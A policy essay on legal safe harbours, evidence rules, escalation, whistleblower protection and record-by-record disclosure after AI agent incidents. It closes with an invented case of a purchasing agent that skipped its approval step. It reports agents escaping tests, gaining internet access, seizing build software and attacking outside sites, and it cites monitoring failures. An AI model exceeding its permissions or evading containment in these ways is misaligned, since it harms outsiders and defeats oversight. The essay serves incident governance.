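IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". Read narrowly, this resembles the 2015 law because it would protect developers only from claims about the act of reporting. The paper also suggests a financial incentive that leaves liability unchanged. Developers would pay a sum upfront and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which makes sense because little is known about how they affect companies.

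Legal protection should depend on whether developers are sharing information or reporting an incident, two activities that the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) warns against confusing. Developers who warn each other about a faulty test mainly need protection from antitrust claims, while a developer that sends the government a root-cause analysis mainly needs limits on who can use it in court.

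Critics can reasonably object that a safe harbour would shield negligence. If a developer could escape liability by filing a report, it would have less reason to seal its test environments. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) treats liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for one proposed set of rules.

This is a strong objection to immunity for the underlying conduct. It also counts against copying the FAA's waiver of penalties, which the FAA designed for individuals who make occasional mistakes. A developer that runs millions of tests could hardly go five years without a violation, and a fine that would ruin a pilot might be trivial to a large company.

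The objection is weaker if the law protects only the report, not the underlying facts, as the hospital and railway laws do. In a lawsuit over the July intrusion, Hugging Face could still obtain the alert and triage note of 27 June and question the staff under oath. It couldn't use the analysis that OpenAI later filed with the government, so it would have to pay its own experts to work out what that analysis already explained. That would be harder on someone like the wiki's administrator, who may not be able to afford an expert.

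A safe harbour would deny claimants a company's candid analysis of an incident, but many companies would never have written that analysis without protection. Lawmakers could reduce the unfairness to claimants by offering the safe harbour only to developers that preserve the original records and promptly give affected outsiders a factual account. They should also withdraw protection from any report that the developer knew was false.

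### Is an agent's transcript fact or analysis?

This division is harder to apply to an agent's transcript. The actions in it are plainly facts, but the chain of thought often contains something like analysis. For example, during one intrusion Mythos 5 wrote that a page seemed to belong to the real internet.

The best test is when and why a person or AI system produced the text. The model wrote that remark while carrying out its task, before anyone was investigating. It resembles a nurse's note that a patient seems to have an infection, which includes a judgement but belongs to the original medical record. On the hospital model, the entire transcript would stay open to discovery, as would monitoring alerts and triage notes, even if an AI system wrote them. The safe harbour could cover investigators' later comments on the transcript, an AI-written summary, and any explanation the model gives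 when investigators question it after the incident.

Experiments are harder to classify. Anthropic learned a great deal by rerunning Mythos 5 from points during the incident with altered evidence. The results look like protected analysis because Anthropic produced them for an investigation. But an outsider suing Anthropic couldn't rerun an unreleased model the way a patient can ask another doctor to read the medical record, so leaving the transcript open would not give the outsider equal access to the facts. A safe harbour should require the developer either to disclose such results or to let a neutral expert repeat the experiment.

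Open transcripts could also expose other people's credentials and data. US rules on cockpit recordings show how a court could deal with this. A court can order access to a recording if the available transcripts don't give a party enough information for a fair trial and the recording is needed to provide it. The court must then limit the recording's use to the case and keep it under seal if it becomes evidence. In a dispute about why an agent acted, a claimant could often meet a similar test for the chain of thought because, as Ezell and colleagues explain, an agent's reasoning can reveal causes that other records don't.

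Leaving transcripts open also creates a risk that developers will stop saving their agents' chains of thought. A developer could run many agents without storing them, whereas a hospital can't easily treat patients without keeping medical records. The safe harbour would have to come with a duty to preserve chains of thought.

### A handful of laboratories

A safe harbour for frontier AI laboratories has to limit what recipients can do with a report, because it can't rely on anonymity. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots in February 2026, so removing a name and a few details can hide a pilot's identity. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier laboratories. If a report described agents attacking a company that hosts AI models, readers could still identify OpenAI after its name was removed.

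Confidential reporting could work better for individuals. The large laboratories and their contractors employ thousands of people, some of whom notice problems that never reach senior managers. An employee could report that on-call staff had no instructions for agents that reached the internet, and the receiving body could conceal the employee's identity even if everyone guessed the company. It would need to keep those reports from both the employer and any agency that could punish the employee, as NASA does for pilots. Anonymity would also be more realistic for businesses that deploy agents, because there are many more of them than there are developers of frontier models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that incident reporting systems can also take reports from users and victims.

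For serious incidents at the laboratories, having few companies is an advantage because an investigator could examine each case. The Mitiga executive's estimate of 80 unauthorised actions in four months would mean about 240 a year. The NTSB handles about six cases per employee a year, so at that rate an equivalent body for AI would need around 40 people. It might well need more, since the August investigation at OpenAI left many questions unanswered.

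American railways combine protection for companies with protection for individuals. Lawyers can't use the companies' compulsory accident reports in damages suits, and NASA runs a separate confidential system where individuals can report close calls. A similar arrangement for AI developers could combine mandatory company reports that claimants couldn't use as evidence with a confidential channel for staff. An employee's report might reveal an incident that the company had left out.

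## How can an organisation decide, record by record?

Before a company can decide who should receive a record, someone with the authority to release it has to know it exists. At OpenAI, the team that noticed disallowed internet access in late May had also seen an agent using the improvised message board. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board in early July, even after the 27 June alert and the Artifactory outage.

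If the responders on 27 June had known about the May sighting, they would have seen that the behaviour was at least a month old, which would have been a stronger reason to stop the run than a single alert. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes security expert Jake Williams, who calls OpenAI's failure to detect later attacks through Artifactory "nothing short of negligence". The charge is fair for the days after 5 July, when responders knew that agents had taken control of the software. The charge is harder to judge for May, because little is known about what the internal team understood or whom it told.

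Telling senior people isn't always enough. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees emailed top executives months before the agents escaped, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to messages the newspaper saw, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, say no extra security followed. A company could make such warnings harder to ignore by requiring a named executive to answer each one in writing and give reasons for any refusal.

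### When must staff escalate?

An escalation rule specifies which events staff should pass on, to whom and how quickly, so the person who notices something odd doesn't have to judge its importance alone. IANS recommends thresholds for unauthorised access, scanning, use of credentials and attempts to bypass controls. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend drills and a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Operators need that channel because an outsider may notice an agent's activity before they do, as Hugging Face did.

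In its August report, OpenAI says it wants its chain-of-thought monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't rule out a false positive within 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule would have stopped the evaluation if it had been applied on 27 June, because responders had confirmed the activity was real. But that alert came from a cybersecurity tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring. In August, the company was still writing broader rules on what staff must escalate and who can pause activity or coordinate notices to outsiders.

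In September, OpenAI added a process for publishing cases of misalignment. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on earlier cases. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that any employee can flag a case. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it sets no deadline for complex ones. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have had no deadline, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

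This is a weakness because cases involving outsiders are the most likely to be complex. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident quickly, but it was following its procedure for security incidents. It didn't announce the wiki episode, which it classed as misalignment similar to behaviour it had already described, according to its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it publicly. A company can reduce this problem by first asking whether an outsider needs a notice, and then classifying the incident.

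### Can staff report a problem safely?

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff raise problems with a manager, the compliance team or an anonymous reporting line. It forbids retaliation and says staff can go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

The policy gives weaker guarantees to someone who reports an AI safety concern than to someone who reports misconduct. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can escalate to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. The policy sets no deadline for this process and mentions no conflict check. There is some reason for the difference,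 since people can honestly disagree about safety. But if an employee had questioned the decision of 27 June, the experts reviewing the concern could have included the people who made that decision.

California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report concerns. They must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to a newspaper. Lawyers writing for Mondaq explain that if an employee shows in court that the company violated these protections, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct. They recommend checking that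 confidentiality agreements don't stop covered employees from reporting incidents.

The danger threshold could exclude someone who reports an event like the June alert, unless they also have reason to believe the company broke the law. Employees in the EU have broader protection for reporting breaches of EU law. According to OpenAI, that protection covers disclosure to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the company and the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

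### Six questions, in order

Once a record reaches someone who can release it, the organisation should ask these questions about each possible recipient:

1. Is there a legal or contractual duty to disclose or withhold the record? Published guidance supports asking this first, since the federal practices tell operators to meet their legal obligations before they share anything voluntarily.
2. Can this recipient prevent or limit harm with the record? The federal practices call for coordination with affected parties, but deciding what would help them is a judgement. An investigator also prevents harm by checking the operator's account, and should count here.
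3. What is the smallest version that suffices? EU data-protection law requires something similar for personal data. For everything else this is a judgement, and the test is whether the recipient could take the protective action with that version alone.
4. What harm could that version do? Security guidance tells senders to consider privacy, reputation and operations. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit is a judgement. An operator's embarrassment may justify asking the recipient not to pass the record on, but it shouldn't justify withholding a record that someone needs.
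5. When does the reason for withholding end? Coordinated disclosure often uses deadlines for security flaws. Extending the idea to every withheld record is a judgement.
6. Who signs, and is that person free of a conflict of interest? Mondaq recommends one executive owner for compliance and review by the company's top lawyer, and OpenAI's policy checks for conflicts in misconduct cases. Applying that check to disclosure decisions is a judgement.

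The order matters because the dangers of disclosing a full record are easy to imagine. An operator that considers these dangers first may refuse to send a transcript full of customer data when the recipient needs only five lines of it.

Many people close to an incident have a conflict of interest. An engineer who ignored an alert shouldn't decide who sees the record of it, and neither should the executive who set the test schedule. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any OpenAI employee can ask for a misalignment case to be made public, but technical staff decide. Those staff understand the evidence, but some may have trained the model, which would give them a conflict of interest too.

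Lawyers and senior leaders can have conflicts of interest too. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation of the wiki episode. Even if the denial is accurate, leaders dealing with the Hugging Face breach had an obvious reason not to announce another scandal. The lawyer should advise on the disclosure decision, but someone who had no part in the incident should make it. A small company might have to ask an outside director.

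### Limiting how far a record travels

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that tell a recipient how far it may pass information on. Security teams have used it for about two decades. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the current standard from an international association of incident-response teams, defines these labels:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER is for people who need to know within the recipient's organisation and its clients. TLP:AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients.
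- TLP:GREEN is for the recipient's wider community, such as other security teams, but not for public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR has no limit. The federal practices carry this label.

A recipient needs the sender's explicit permission to share more widely. The sender can also add its own conditions, and sometimes should, because the definitions can be narrower than the sender expects. "Clients" means people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. TLP:AMBER would probably have let Irregular warn the AI developers whose models it tested, but a model vendor's ordinary customers might not count as clients. An operator that wants the vendor to warn those customers should add a line such as "You may share this with customers using the same model."

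CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) says that a company needs permission to pass TLP:AMBER information to firms that provide its outsourced services, such as its website or payments. An affected outsider may therefore need permission to consult the firm that runs its ordering system. But even under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, a recipient can use what it learns to protect other organisations, as long as it doesn't share the information.

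The labels aren't legally binding and don't override freedom-of-information laws or other legal duties. A court can still order a recipient to hand over a document marked TLP:RED. The labels are most useful on the first day of an incident, when nobody has time to negotiate a confidentiality agreement.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a catering company uses an AI agent to buy packaging. The agent runs on a vendor's model, and its instructions say that an employee must approve any order above $1,000. On Monday night, the vendor changes the model without telling customers. Over the next two days, the agent places 14 orders of $1,900 each with one supplier, totalling $26,600, without asking anyone.

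An alert about unusual spending goes off on Tuesday afternoon. A clerk writes "probably stocking up for December" and closes the alert. On Thursday, the supplier phones to check the quantities, and the caterer stops the agent. By then, the supplier has shipped three orders and begun making the rest.

The caterer last ran its 200 saved purchasing tasks in October, when the agent skipped the approval step in two. On Friday, it runs them again with the same settings, and the agent skips the step in 31. The rate has risen from 1% to 15.5%, or about five standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain the change. The caterer also made a mistake of its own by relying on written instructions and setting no spending limit in its payment system.

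One contract requires the caterer to dispute an order within five business days, and another requires it to cooperate with its insurer, which sends an investigator. The orders fit the federal definition of a control incident, but reporting them is voluntary. California's reporting law doesn't apply because the caterer hasn't trained a model. The transcripts contain customers' names and addresses, but the agent sent none of these to the supplier.

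The caterer has no duty to send the platform test results to the vendor, but only the vendor can find out what changed and protect its other customers. The results and a few invented orders that reproduce the fault would be enough, and they would reveal almost nothing about the caterer's business. The caterer should therefore send them on Friday, labelled TLP:AMBER with permission for the vendor to warn its other customers. The operations manager set up the agent without a spending limit, so the finance director signs the disclosure instead.

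The triage note is harder to decide on. The supplier can't use it to prevent any harm, and it identifies a clerk, so the table below lists it as withheld from the supplier. But withholding it also protects the caterer, because the note shows that the caterer could have stopped the agent on Tuesday. The summary of the alert given to the supplier should therefore state that an employee saw the alert that day and took no action.

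In the table, "redacted" means without customers' details or commercial secrets. "On request" means that a recipient who explains why they want the record can see it, redacted if necessary. The government column covers a voluntary report to the centres at NIST and the NSA.

| Record | Vendor | Supplier | Government | Insurer's investigator | Public | Timing and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
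| Transcript | On request | Summary | Withheld | Redacted | Withheld | Thursday for the supplier, which needs the order numbers to stop production. The vendor can start with the test results. |
| Chain of thought | Redacted | Withheld | Withheld | Redacted | Withheld | Friday for the vendor. It may show how the model interpreted the approval rule, which the supplier can't act on. |
| Alert | Withheld | Summary | Summary | Full | Withheld | Within a week. The supplier can fairly ask when the caterer first had a warning. |
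| Triage note | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Full | Withheld | As soon as the investigator asks. It identifies a clerk, and the alert summary covers the decision. |
| Platform test results | Full | Summary | Summary | Full | Summary | Friday for the vendor, and 14 days later for the public. Other users of the model need to check their agents. |
| Customer data | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | On request | Withheld | No end date. The investigator can inspect it at the caterer's office to confirm that none got out. |
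| Lawyer's memo | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Review when the dispute over payment ends. Sharing it could forfeit privilege. |
| After-action report | Redacted | Summary | Redacted | Full | Summary | Within 30 days. Recipients can see what the caterer has repaired, including its missing spending limit. |

Published guidance supports contacting the supplier, preserving the evidence and offering a report to the federal agencies. It doesn't cover whether the supplier should get a transcript or a summary, so nearly every cell in the table is a judgement, as are the 14-day and 30-day periods. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to study how its information-sharing guidance could deal with technical evidence from AI incidents. That work might eventually settle some of these choices.

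A security executive writing in TechRadar recommends treating an agent's own account of events as an unverified claim, so the investigator should check it against the supplier's order records.

### If the supplier threatens to sue, or the vendor doesn't answer

Suppose that the supplier's lawyer demands the full $26,600 and threatens to sue, while everything else stays the same. The caterer must first stop any automatic deletion of relevant records, including the clerk's note. Four cells then change:

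| Record | Recipient | Before | After the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Supplier | Summary | Redacted |
| After-action report | Supplier | Summary | Withheld |
| After-action report | Vendor | Redacted | Withheld |
| After-action report | Public | Summary | Withheld |

The supplier gets more of the facts and less of the analysis. It could obtain the relevant transcripts in a lawsuit anyway, and seeing them early may help the two companies settle for less than a trial would cost. The after-action report contains the caterer's opinion of its own mistakes, which the supplier could use against it. The vendor might also become an opponent if the caterer tries to recover its losses. The caterer should release the report to all three when the dispute ends. Until then, it can tell them that it has added a spending limit.

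The vendor still gets the full test results, because a dispute about payment doesn't justify leaving its other customers exposed. The government's copy can also stay the same if it doesn't cover who should pay.

A demand from an authority would change the answer to the first question, because the caterer might then be legally required to hand over records it had planned to withhold. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

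Now suppose instead that nobody threatens to sue, but the vendor sends only automated replies for 14 days. The caterer should try another contact, such as its account manager or the cloud company that sells access to the model. If that fails, two cells change:

| Record | Recipient | Before | After 14 days without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform test results | Government | Summary | Full |
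| Platform test results | Public | Summary | Full |

The vendor's other customers would normally expect the vendor to warn them, so the caterer now has to give them enough detail to test their own agents. It should first check that its contract lets it publish test results. If the contract forbids this, the caterer can still ask them to check whether their agents have started skipping approval steps.

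The 14-day limit would be too short for many security flaws. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers vulnerabilities the company discovers while using other companies' software, but the caterer has found a change in behaviour, not a security flaw. Publishing the results mainly helps people whose agents may be spending money without permission. If the vendor replies on day 20 with a different explanation, the caterer should add it to the published results and run the tests again.
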